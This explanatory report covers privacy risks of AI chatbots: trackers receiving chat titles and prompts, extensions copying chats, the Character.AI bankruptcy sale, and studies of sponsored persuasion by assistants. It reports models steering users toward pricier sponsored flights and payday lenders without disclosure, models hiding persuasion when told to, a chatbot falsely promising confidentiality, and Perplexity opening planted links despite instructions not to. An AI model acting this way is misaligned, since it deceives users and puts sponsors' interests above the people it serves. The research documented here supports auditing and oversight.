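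Prompts can leak in other ways too. You.com put the user's prompt in the page's address, which trackers usually collect by default. Writesonic and ZenoChat used Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service that records what visitors see and do so that site owners can study how people use their sites. Clarity captured the prompt from the box where the user typed it.

Bekos and colleagues believe these leaks were inadvertent. The companies had installed ordinary web tools without considering what page titles on a chatbot's site contain. Their privacy policies said that they collected page views and clicks, but not that this data could reveal the subject of a chat. Several companies promised in their policies not to sell or share data for targeted advertising, although advertising and analytics pixels on their sites were collecting parts of chats. A developer could prevent the most common leak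 by giving every chat page the same neutral title.

### How many assistants leak conversations

Three teams measured these leaks in 2026. Bekos and colleagues worked from the eastern United States, used free accounts and accepted all cookies. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what each site sent until it finished replying. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, a team based mainly at the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, asked nine assistants health questions in May and also tested eight of the assistants' Android apps. They reported the results in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*.

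| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 20 websites | 42 websites, 17 of them for education, health or law | Nine websites and eight Android apps |
| Test | One prompt, until the reply ended | Two prompts in separate chats, then moving between the chats | Health questions with different cookie choices and types of account |
| Contact with other companies | 17 sites shared some information | On average, 13 tracking domains per session on general-purpose sites | Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking service |
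| Data about chats | 15 sites sent chat addresses or ID numbers, and three sent chat text to Clarity | 21 sites sent titles, and nine sent prompts word for word | Six websites and three apps sent addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots |

The most serious leaks contained the conversation itself. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Clarity both the question about pregnancy tests and parts of the reply. Bekos and colleagues tested 17 specialised sites and found that five sent prompts word for word. Health sites passed on one of the researchers' test prompts, which described feeling anxious and having trouble sleeping.

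Health sites leaked the least of the three specialised groups. About 3% of their requests to trackers contained a title, a prompt or an email address, compared with 9% for law sites and 24% for education sites. A single site, SciSpace, accounted for roughly 80% of the education sites' leaks, so these differences may reflect the choices of a few companies more than the fields they work in.

A chat's address usually reveals less than its title, but it can sometimes give access to the whole conversation. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that links to Grok chats were public by default, so anyone who received the address could read the chat. On ChatGPT and Claude, an outsider who has only the address of an unshared chat can't open it.

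The teams got different totals partly because they counted different things. Jazlan and colleagues included sites that sent only a chat's address or ID number, while Bekos and colleagues counted titles and prompts. Jazlan and colleagues also stopped recording after one reply, so they would have missed titles that a site sends only when the user opens another chat.

The teams also disagreed about what counts as a third party. Gemini's page sends chat titles to Google Analytics, but Jazlan and colleagues didn't count this because Google owns both services. Rijo (2026) explains in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that Oliveira and colleagues counted advertising and analytics services even when they belonged to the assistant's owner. A Gemini user's chat title stays within Google but still moves from the chatbot to a service that measures web traffic.

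Some of the results conflict. Jazlan and colleagues found a word from their prompt in data that Claude's site sent to Intercom, a customer support company. Bekos and colleagues didn't find Claude leaking titles, and neither did Oliveira and colleagues, according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026). Jazlan and colleagues also saw ChatOn and Genspark send conversation text to Clarity, but Bekos and colleagues found only titles leaving those two sites.

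The sites may have changed between tests, or the teams' software may have detected different data. For example, Jazlan and colleagues decompressed data before searching it. All three teams ran each test only once or a few times, so a finding about one assistant in one month is less certain than the general pattern.

Half of the 42 sites sent titles to trackers, but this doesn't mean that half of all conversations leak, because many of the worst leaks were on services much smaller than ChatGPT. The studies also recorded only what left the user's browser or phone, so they missed anything a company's servers later sent elsewhere.

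### Linking a chat to a name

A tracker that receives a chat title usually also receives a cookie ID, but not a name. An email address can identify the user, and many chatbot sites send one to trackers when a user registers or logs in.

Bekos and colleagues report that 19 of the 21 sites that sent titles to trackers also sent the user's email address to another company. On 15 of those 19, a single company received both. Writesonic, You.com and AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both in the same request, so the recipient didn't need to match the title to the email address. AI Lawyer's requests went to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

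On some of the other sites, the recipient could link the title to the email address through a shared cookie. On others, it would have had to rely on weaker clues, such as an IP address. ChatGPT sent the email address and the title to different companies, which made them harder to link.

Some sites hash the address before sending it, as SeaArt did with TikTok in Jazlan and colleagues' test, but the recipient can still match it.

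Some companies receive the address for purposes other than advertising. When a user opens a chat on Claude or Mistral's Le Chat, the page sends the user's name and email address to Intercom, even if the user never asks for help. A support company only needs to identify the people who write to it. According to MacSouverain, Oliveira and colleagues found that Intercom also received the addresses of the chats.

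Phone apps can use the advertising ID for the same purpose. Cornelißen reports that Copilot's Android app sent the phone's advertising ID to Adjust, a company that measures advertising. Claude's Android app sent location coordinates and a device ID to Sift Science, which detects fraud. Sharing this data could help stop criminals from opening accounts, but it also gives another company a record of where the user was.

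Google received more than 40% of the requests that the 25 general-purpose chatbots sent to trackers, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received over 70%. These companies already hold advertising profiles of many of the chatbots' users, so a leaked title could be much more useful to them than to a small analytics firm, which may know nothing else about the user.

### What private modes, cookie choices and subscriptions change

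Private chats gave the best protection in these tests. Seven of the 20 chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues tested had a private or temporary mode, which typically keeps a chat out of the user's history and memory. The researchers saw no prompts, titles, chat addresses, names or email addresses go to other companies from chats in this mode. The sites still contacted three outside companies: Google, Datadog (which monitors websites' performance) and Mapbox (which supplies maps).

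There are a few reasons to be cautious about the private-mode results. The researchers started recording only after switching to private mode, so they missed anything the site sent while loading. None of the three sites that sent conversation text to Clarity had a private mode. In the notices users saw when they opened a private chat, companies promised less storage and training but didn't mention trackers, so they could add trackers to private chats without breaking those promises.

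Refusing cookies helps on some services, but trackers kept collecting data after a refusal on four of the nine assistants, Cornelißen reports. According to Rijo, Oliveira and colleagues found that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after they rejected non-essential cookies. That figure includes services that do ordinary work, such as reporting errors, so it isn't the share of leaks that continued.

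If users of Claude's site accept all cookies, their browser sends records of their activity to Anthropic's servers, which pass them on to 11 advertising platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google. Refusing cookies stops this, along with Meta's pixel and the data sent to Datadog. Intercom still receives the chat's URL and the user's email address, because Anthropic classes Intercom as necessary.

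This method, known as server-side tracking, also gets around ad blockers, which can stop a browser from contacting Facebook but not one company's server from contacting another's. Grok used a similar relay to send chat addresses and titles to Meta and TikTok. According to MacSouverain, refusing cookies on Grok's website stopped the data flows from users' own chats. Android had no cookie banner, and accepting an app's terms of use was enough to switch on its trackers.

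Paying for a subscription made no clear difference to tracking. Someone who buys ChatGPT Plus won't see ads in ChatGPT but may still be tracked. Oliveira and colleagues left out the plans companies buy for their staff, so their results may not apply to those.

Sharing a chat exposes much more. On all nine services, anyone with the link could read a shared chat, and on some, outside companies received data from the sharing page. When someone opened a shared Grok chat and accepted cookies, Meta and TikTok received the chat's title and the user's latest question. TikTok also received a picture of the conversation. One example in the study showed a question about a biopsy result. Because the visitor decides whether to accept cookies, the person who wrote the question has no control over whether these companies receive the data.

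### Does anyone use the leaked data?

None of the three teams could see what companies did with the data they received. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that Oliveira and colleagues stressed they had no evidence of recipients reading conversations. From outside, researchers can't tell whether a conversation's title sits unread in an analytics database or software uses it to choose ads.

Oliveira and colleagues planted links in conversations to see whether anyone would open them. The links in Grok chats received 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries over periods of hours to days. This suggests that a person or an automated system processed the chats after they were written, but it doesn't show who or what opened the links. Perplexity's own systems opened links planted in its chats, even when instructed not to in the prompt, so such visits can come from an assistant's owner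 without any tracker being involved.

In *LeakyLM*, the newsletter writer ndurner argued that IMDEA's early findings, published in May, overstated the evidence on ChatGPT and Claude. A tracker that received the address of an ordinary ChatGPT chat couldn't open the chat, so ndurner thought it misleading to call this a leak of the conversation. The objection is right about addresses, but it doesn't apply to Grok.

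A chat's title can contain the fact the user most wants to keep private. Grok titled one of the researchers' test chats "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms". A company that received only that title wouldn't know whether the user was ill, worried about a parent or writing an essay, but an advertiser could still want to reach the user in any of these cases.

Some companies have changed their sites. Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on 3 April 2026. Bekos and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that their tests had found collecting chat titles, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after they reported it. These changes suggest that an assistant can work without such leaks. As of 10 September, however, Grok's chat links were still public, and its owner, xAI, hadn't answered the April report from Oliveira and colleagues.

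Perplexity may have made the change in response to a class action that an anonymous user filed on 31 March against Perplexity, Meta and Google over the trackers on Perplexity's site. According to ndurner, another class action alleges that OpenAI disclosed users' queries, chat topics and email-linked identifiers to Meta and Google through Facebook's pixel and Google Analytics.

These complaints contain allegations, not findings by a court. The measurements support the claim that chatbot sites sent titles and identifiers to advertising companies, but they don't show what any particular plaintiff typed or that Meta or Google used it.

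OpenAI also shares identifiers for its own marketing, under a policy from April 2026. This is separate from the ads it sells in ChatGPT, because here OpenAI is the advertiser. For example, a social network could use an identifier to recognise someone who already has a ChatGPT account and leave them out of a campaign for new users. An identifier reveals much less than a chat, but the social network can still learn from it that the person uses ChatGPT.

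In August OpenAI added a note about third-party trackers to its privacy policy. Oliveira and colleagues didn't say whether their research had prompted it. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) quotes one of them, Guillermo Suárez-Tangil, as saying in May that assistants' policies acknowledged sharing data with "business partners" but never clearly stated that this included conversations.

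### Extensions that copy whole chats

Browser extensions often have permission to read the pages a user visits, because they need it to block ads, translate text or fill in passwords. On an AI assistant's page, this permission can let an extension collect the user's messages and the assistant's replies, as well as the chat's title.

In December 2025 Koi Security reported that Urban VPN, a free browser extension with more than six million users on Chrome, had been copying users' conversations with AI assistants for an affiliated data company. The extension had promised to protect people's privacy. The companies behind the assistants hadn't sent the conversations anywhere, and the assistants' privacy settings couldn't stop the copying because the extension ran in the user's browser.

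The Urban VPN case is better evidence of chats entering the data trade than anything in the three measurements. The trackers on chatbot sites mostly belonged to advertising platforms and analytics firms, which may have received titles as a by-product of counting visits. Urban VPN collected the conversations themselves and intended them for a data company. Uninstalling the extension would stop the copying but wouldn't delete the conversations it had already sent.

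Some browser extensions add an AI assistant that can summarise the open page or answer questions about it. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, which shares two authors with Jazlan and colleagues' study, audited nine of these extensions and found that some sent page content, prompts and identifiers to trackers. The page content could include what users had typed into forms.

Here the private information can come from a website unconnected to the assistant. If the payroll manager asks such an extension to explain his payslip, it may read his salary, address and tax code from his employer's site. He has typed only a short question, so he may not think he has told the assistant any of this. A clinic or bank can keep trackers off its own pages, but its patients or customers may still install an extension that reads those pages.

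### The sale of Character.AI

A company that never sells its users' chats may still have to sell its assets, which can include those chats. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, therapists or romantic partners. It was once worth more than $1 billion, but by October 2026 at least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm to users' mental health. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October and asked the court to let it sell or license substantially all its assets, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

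The first proposal for those assets covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Bradbury, 2026, *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*). It also covered IP addresses, location data and the company's internal risk scores. Users had told the chatbots about their medical histories and families, and some had written about suicide.

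Character.AI's privacy policy said the company could transfer personal information if somebody bought the business. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office nevertheless called the policy "ambiguous" about chats in a court filing on 27 October (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company had last changed the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The office wanted Character.AI to show what earlier versions had said and how it had told users about the changes.

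The filing also quoted one of the company's own chatbots. When a user asked whether conversations were private, it replied that it wouldn't share them "without your explicit permission" and described itself as "a safe, confidential space". A chatbot can give a plausible answer that doesn't reflect its owner's policy, and it has no control over whether the company shares conversations. But a user could reasonably have believed it, particularly a child talking to a character that acted as a friend.

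The Justice Department's office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser who would tell the court which data the company could sell and on what terms. The office was especially concerned about data on minors and health. The court can restrict or block such a sale.

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data. Character.ai's 48-page standard contract for bidders contained none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. A coalition of 42 attorneys general later objected to the proposed sale itself.

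The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was hard to assess because it had no history. It was formed in Delaware one day before Character.AI selected its initial $10 million offer. The offer covered the app, the AI models, users' chats and Character.AI's accounts with ad networks, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*. The bidder belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by a New York investment firm, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

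Smirks and Pangs signed a sale agreement on 16 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the agreement depended on a court order that would let the chats move to the buyer without further consent from users. The agreement's privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed, leaving them to rely on the old privacy policy, the law and any conditions the judge had written into the order.

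Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the old policy would bind a new owner at first. But the owner could change its practices if users agreed, and some users might agree in return for a reward. She argued that users should at least have to consent before their data goes to a buyer.

One reason to include the chats in a sale of the app is that people who have talked to the same character for a year may want to continue, and a buyer can't offer them that without their history. A sale also raises money for Character.AI's creditors. But the case for including the chats is much weaker for people who have stopped using the app. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide and 21 million US accounts, so many of those accounts probably belonged to people who no longer used it.

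Asking for consent would separate these groups. Active users could agree the next time they opened the app, and the company could delete the chats of anyone who didn't answer. The buyer would get fewer records and might pay less, but most of the chats it lost would belong to people who had no use for its service.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction, which ended on 2 December, with a bid worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at about $24.7 million. Disney, whose earlier offer had set the auction's starting point, agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

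The winning bid comes to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million US accounts, though that price also includes the brand, the app and the models, not just the chat histories. The bid shows how cheaply a large collection of intimate conversations can change hands when the company that holds it fails.

The objections seem to have had some effect. Character.AI says the sale now excludes the accounts and data of people under 18. This may not protect children who gave a false age when they signed up, unless the company has identified them as minors in some other way.

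Adults' chats will go to the new owner if the court approves the sale. It had not done so by 5 December, and Faisal reports that a hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide. Until the sale closes, users can download their data and delete their accounts, but people who stopped using the app long ago may not know that it is for sale.

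## Whether assistants can steer what people buy

A pram maker that could influence an assistant's advice would not need to buy anyone's chats. The woman who wants a pram has already told ChatGPT her budget and how many stairs she climbs, and she is asking it what to buy. A company could show her a labelled ad beside the answer, put a sponsored recommendation inside the answer, or adjust the answer to her personality, her income or how tired and worried she is that night.

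### What assistants do now

The large assistant companies have announced only labelled ads that are separate from the answer, and OpenAI says its ads don't influence the answer. Microsoft's Copilot adds an "ad voice", a line explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, no publicly documented service was known, as of May 2026, to let advertisers bid for a place in the text of an answer.

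Some paid recommendations reach assistants through outside tools. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. If an assistant searches a shopping tool for light prams, the tool may return a list that includes paid placements, and the assistant writes its answer from that list.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues examined 101,363 open MCP servers for *Ads for Agents* (2026) and found signs of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected were explicitly labelled as sponsored. Many were affiliate links, which pay the tool's operator a commission on a sale, so the tool might have listed the product even without the commission. The researchers queried the tools directly, so they didn't measure how often assistants passed the ads on to users.

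The public evidence for answers that exploit a user's traits or weak moments on an advertiser's behalf comes only from experiments.

### Ads that pass for suggestions

Tang, Sun and colleagues tested ads inside chatbot answers in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), before ChatGPT carried any. They told 179 Americans that the study was about a chatbot's personality, then gave them tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For two-thirds of participants, software guessed their interests from their messages, picked a relevant product at random and told the model to work it into its replies. Half of this group also saw a "Sponsored" label.

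At least two-thirds of the people in each group shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." When the ads were labelled, about half of the people who saw them said they hadn't noticed the label. People rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads, perhaps because the brand names looked like sources. Ratings were lower when the ads were labelled, and many people called the practice manipulative once the researchers asked about it.

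Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so small differences in ratings mean little. The chatbot mentioned products nearly eight times per conversation on average. A real service might show fewer ads, which would annoy people less but could be even harder to notice. The study measured people's opinions of the chatbot, not whether they bought anything.

### Steering people towards a book

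In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they could keep it. Some used an ordinary search page, while others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

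| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

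Each person's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero, and the group's score is the average across everyone in it.

If people had chosen at random, the middle column would show about 20%. Moving from search to chat made little difference when the model described every book neutrally. When the model was told to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and the effect was similar across the five models.

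The models praised the sponsored books and talked down the others. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often added warnings to descriptions of its rivals. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models used these tactics more. The models decided when to use each tactic, so this doesn't prove which one worked. An assistant could favour a pram in the same way without saying anything false, by giving it a paragraph and its rivals a line each.

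Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, so people the model had steered seemed to value their choice as much as anyone else. However, the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people gave theirs up for a dollar. People are easier to steer when they hardly care about the choice, so a woman spending $600 of her own money on a pram might compare more prams and be harder to persuade.

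When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the model had tried to persuade. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, a change that could be due to chance.

### Sales on real websites

Chatbots have also raised sales in real shops, though by much less. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent made by his own company. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, a general-purpose model or no agent. Offering Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Tannenbaum also cites an independent study by Fang and colleagues, which found that a chatbot raised sales by 16.3% on a large retail platform.

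These agents sold the sites' own goods and services. The trials therefore show that a chatbot can get people to buy more from a shop, but they do not show whether a sponsor can turn people away from a better product. Shoppers also have reason to expect a shop's own chatbot to favour that shop, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about prams may expect neutral advice.

Javo's maker trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations, which Tannenbaum says were collected with consent. For part of the training, the company compared replies made at similar points in different conversations. It taught the model to prefer replies followed by a booking or a stated plan to buy over replies followed by the customer leaving. A model trained this way can learn which sales tactics work without anyone specifying them.

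*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) used volunteers' browsing, searches and chats to show that, outside shops, assistants can move people towards brands they had previously shown no interest in. Nobody had to pay for the assistants to mention those brands. The researchers only observed people, so their evidence on cause and effect is weaker than a randomised trial's.

### When the sponsor's product costs more

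In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and asked them to favour certain airlines, but left the decision to the models. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

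On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. Rich people can more easily afford to pay twice as much, but they get nothing extra for it. The result also shows that a personal detail can change a recommendation even if the company never tells the model to use it.

In another test, the user asked by name for a flight that was cheaper than the sponsored one, and many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. Telling models to serve only the customer helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when told this.

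Users may be able to avoid most sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study with 12 models. When the user made this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten openly available models and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. But the models had only two flights to compare. A shopping assistant has to choose a few prams from hundreds for its table, and a sponsor could influence that choice.

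Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and then described a user in financial distress. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 96% of theirs. Of these tests, this one came closest to exploiting a user's moment of weakness. But the models had been instructed to promote the lenders, so the results don't show how ChatGPT treats its users. Both OpenAI models were also old.

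### Whether a label is enough

In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when there were no labels, and most people (55.5%) still did when shown a warning and labels. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, so they don't prove that labels are useless. The labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

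Labels may work better if they disclose the chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive on policy questions when people were told it was meant to persuade them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels in an experiment with 2,610 people, including some that warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

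A label on a separate ad covers everything the advertiser has paid for, but a label inside an assistant's answer may not. If an assistant recommends a sponsored pram and adds a warning about its rival, a label on the first pram doesn't show that the sponsorship may also have influenced the warning.

### What personal data adds to persuasion

Early evidence suggested that tailoring a message to its reader made it more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four studies with 1,788 people, in which messages ChatGPT had written to suit people's psychological profiles influenced them more than messages that weren't personalised.

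In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than when they debated a human who lacked them. For GPT-4 without the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

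The effect of the facts themselves is the ratio between the two results:

**1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49**

The odds were therefore about 49% higher with personal details. The paper originally called this difference statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that this was a calculation error and the difference was not significant. The true effect could be anywhere from a 2.9% reduction in the odds to a 127.6% increase. GPT-4 with personal details still outperformed human opponents in the debates, but the results no longer establish that the details were the reason.

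A much larger study found that personalisation had a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some also received nine facts about the person, such as age and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points overall on a 100-point scale, and by less than one point with each method. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic instruction to persuade. But methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

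The corrected debate result doesn't contradict this, because its wide range includes a small benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is the better guide to how much a personal file adds to a political argument, because they let people discuss their own opinions and had enough participants to detect a difference of less than half a point. In the debate study, only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and they had to defend a side the researchers had assigned.

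Every model in the larger study could respond to what the person had just written, whether or not it had a file on them. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much the extra data added beyond the conversation itself, and are weaker evidence about the effect of what people reveal while they talk.

Studies of political persuasion are also a limited guide to shopping. They can show that a conversation changes opinions and that some of the change lasts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But people can change a survey answer without spending any money, so a change of opinion may not lead to a purchase. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

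In shopping, personal data may be much more useful for choosing which product to advertise and when than for choosing the ad's wording. Knowing that a parent lives up four flights of stairs is a strong clue to which pram they will buy, while a voter's age is only a weak clue to which argument will persuade them. Wernerfelt and colleagues found that advertisers on Meta paid more to win each new customer when they lost data from other sites. That data helped choose who saw an ad but didn't change its wording.

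Tests of product ads also suggest that general persuasive skill matters. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written ads tailored to personality did about as well as human-written ones among 400 people. When the ads instead used general appeals, such as an expert's authority or a product's popularity, 800 people preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. Both experiments compared AI with human writers, so they can't show how much personal data helps. Participants also only chose between ads and didn't buy anything.

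None of these studies tested whether people are easier to influence when they are vulnerable. The payroll manager writes to an assistant at two in the morning, short of sleep and afraid he is too old to retrain. A college's offer might persuade him more easily then than at lunchtime, but a study of paid volunteers' political opinions can't show whether it would.

### What an audit would have to observe

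An auditor who sees an assistant recommend a sponsor's pram doesn't know whether it would have recommended the same one without the sponsor. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* therefore defines commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

**influence = P(product recommended, with the sponsor's intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)**

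The user and the situation must be the same in both cases. If an assistant recommends the pram in 300 of 1,000 runs with the sponsor's instruction and in 120 of 1,000 without it, the influence is 18 percentage points. The paper distinguishes four things a sponsor could affect, which require different evidence:

| What the sponsor affects | Example | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| The product | The answer names the sponsor's pram | Answers to the same question with and without the sponsor |
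| The framing | The answer stresses weight, where the sponsor's pram does well, and leaves out price | Both sets of answers, including what each omits |
| The next step | The assistant searches only the sponsor's shop | Logs of the tools it used and the ones it passed over |
| The user's preferences | Months of chats treat the sponsor's brand as the standard choice | Records of many sessions, the assistant's memory and a comparison group |

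Outsiders can usually see only the finished answer. To check whether the assistant steered a shopper, they would need the company to give them the hidden instructions, the scores it used to rank products and a version of the answer produced without the sponsor. The assistant's questions could also influence what people buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studied this with simulated shopping. For example, an assistant that asks about style but never about budget could lead the woman to a more expensive pram. The simulation offers no evidence about how real shoppers would respond.

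An audit would also have to ask each question many times. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which collected answers to 117 real shopping questions, notes that repeating a request can produce different products. Suppose a sponsor raises a pram's chance of being recommended from 12% to 15%. With 100 runs with the sponsor and 100 without, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance, while 5,000 runs of each would reveal it reliably. The paper also argues that auditors should test the websites people use, not the programming interfaces that companies sell to developers.

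Small measurement errors can also hide the effect. Maier and colleagues used one model to judge another's answers, but at first they set the limit on the judge's output length too low. The output was cut off before the verdict, so the software recorded every answer as "unclear". This produced a sponsored rate of 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%.

Paid items from outside tools would be easier to monitor. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools mark each one in a separate data field, with the advertiser's name and why the item was selected. The assistant's app could then show this information to the user regardless of what the model wrote. The proposal relies on operators to declare their ads, though an auditor could compare the declarations with the affiliate codes in the links.

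### When a sponsored offer helps

A sponsored offer can still be the best one for the user. Suppose a new company makes a light pram and offers $80 off, but the assistant leaves it out of its answer because few websites mention it. An ad for it could save the user money and another evening of searching. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* accepts that people short of time may benefit from systems that bring relevant products to their attention.

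Some evidence suggests that people like shopping this way. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) studied a product adviser with seven participants. Six said they would use or try one, and four of them mentioned saving time or effort. Two of the seven said a commercial version might steer them to more expensive products. In the book experiment, people who chatted were more satisfied than people who searched, but they weren't more confident that their book suited them.

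Both trials in real shops also counted returns. Fang and colleagues found no increase, and Tannenbaum reports that returns and complaints stayed within limits set in advance. These results count against the idea that the extra sales were mostly purchases people regretted. But returns are a weak test of whether people got a good deal, because someone who paid twice as much for an equivalent flight might never find out.

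An assistant saves shoppers time mainly by comparing products, which doesn't require a sponsor. Sponsorship can add a product that the comparison missed, but a labelled ad below the answer can do that without changing the advice. Sponsors have the most reason to pay for a place in the answer itself when the assistant wouldn't otherwise have recommended their product. Sometimes the assistant will have overlooked a good product, and sometimes it will have had a good reason to leave it out.

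## What the law forbids and where it stops

American privacy law mostly applies when a company passes personal data to somebody else, while European law also covers what a company does with data it keeps. This difference hardly matters for data brokers, whose business is passing data on, but it matters much more for a company that keeps users' chats with its AI assistant and sells advertisers a way to reach those users.

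The table applies the main rules to four acts.

| Act | US federal law | California law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broker sells a profile | Mostly legal, with special rules for credit decisions and certain foreign buyers | Legal if the broker registers, but people can opt out and demand deletion | Needs a legal basis, and usually explicit consent for health data |
| A tracker receives a chat title | Illegal if it breaks a promise or causes serious injury | People can opt out if the recipient uses the title for ads | Needs consent in advance unless the tracker is strictly necessary |
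| A bankrupt company sells its chats | The court decides, sometimes after advice from a privacy ombudsman | Doesn't count as selling data if the buyer takes over the business | Seller and buyer both still need a legal basis |
| An assistant uses past chats to choose ads | No specific rule | Doesn't count as selling or sharing data, though some limits apply | Generally needs consent |

### The FTC's general power

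The United States has no general federal privacy law, so privacy protection depends heavily on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something material, meaning that it affects what people choose or do. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

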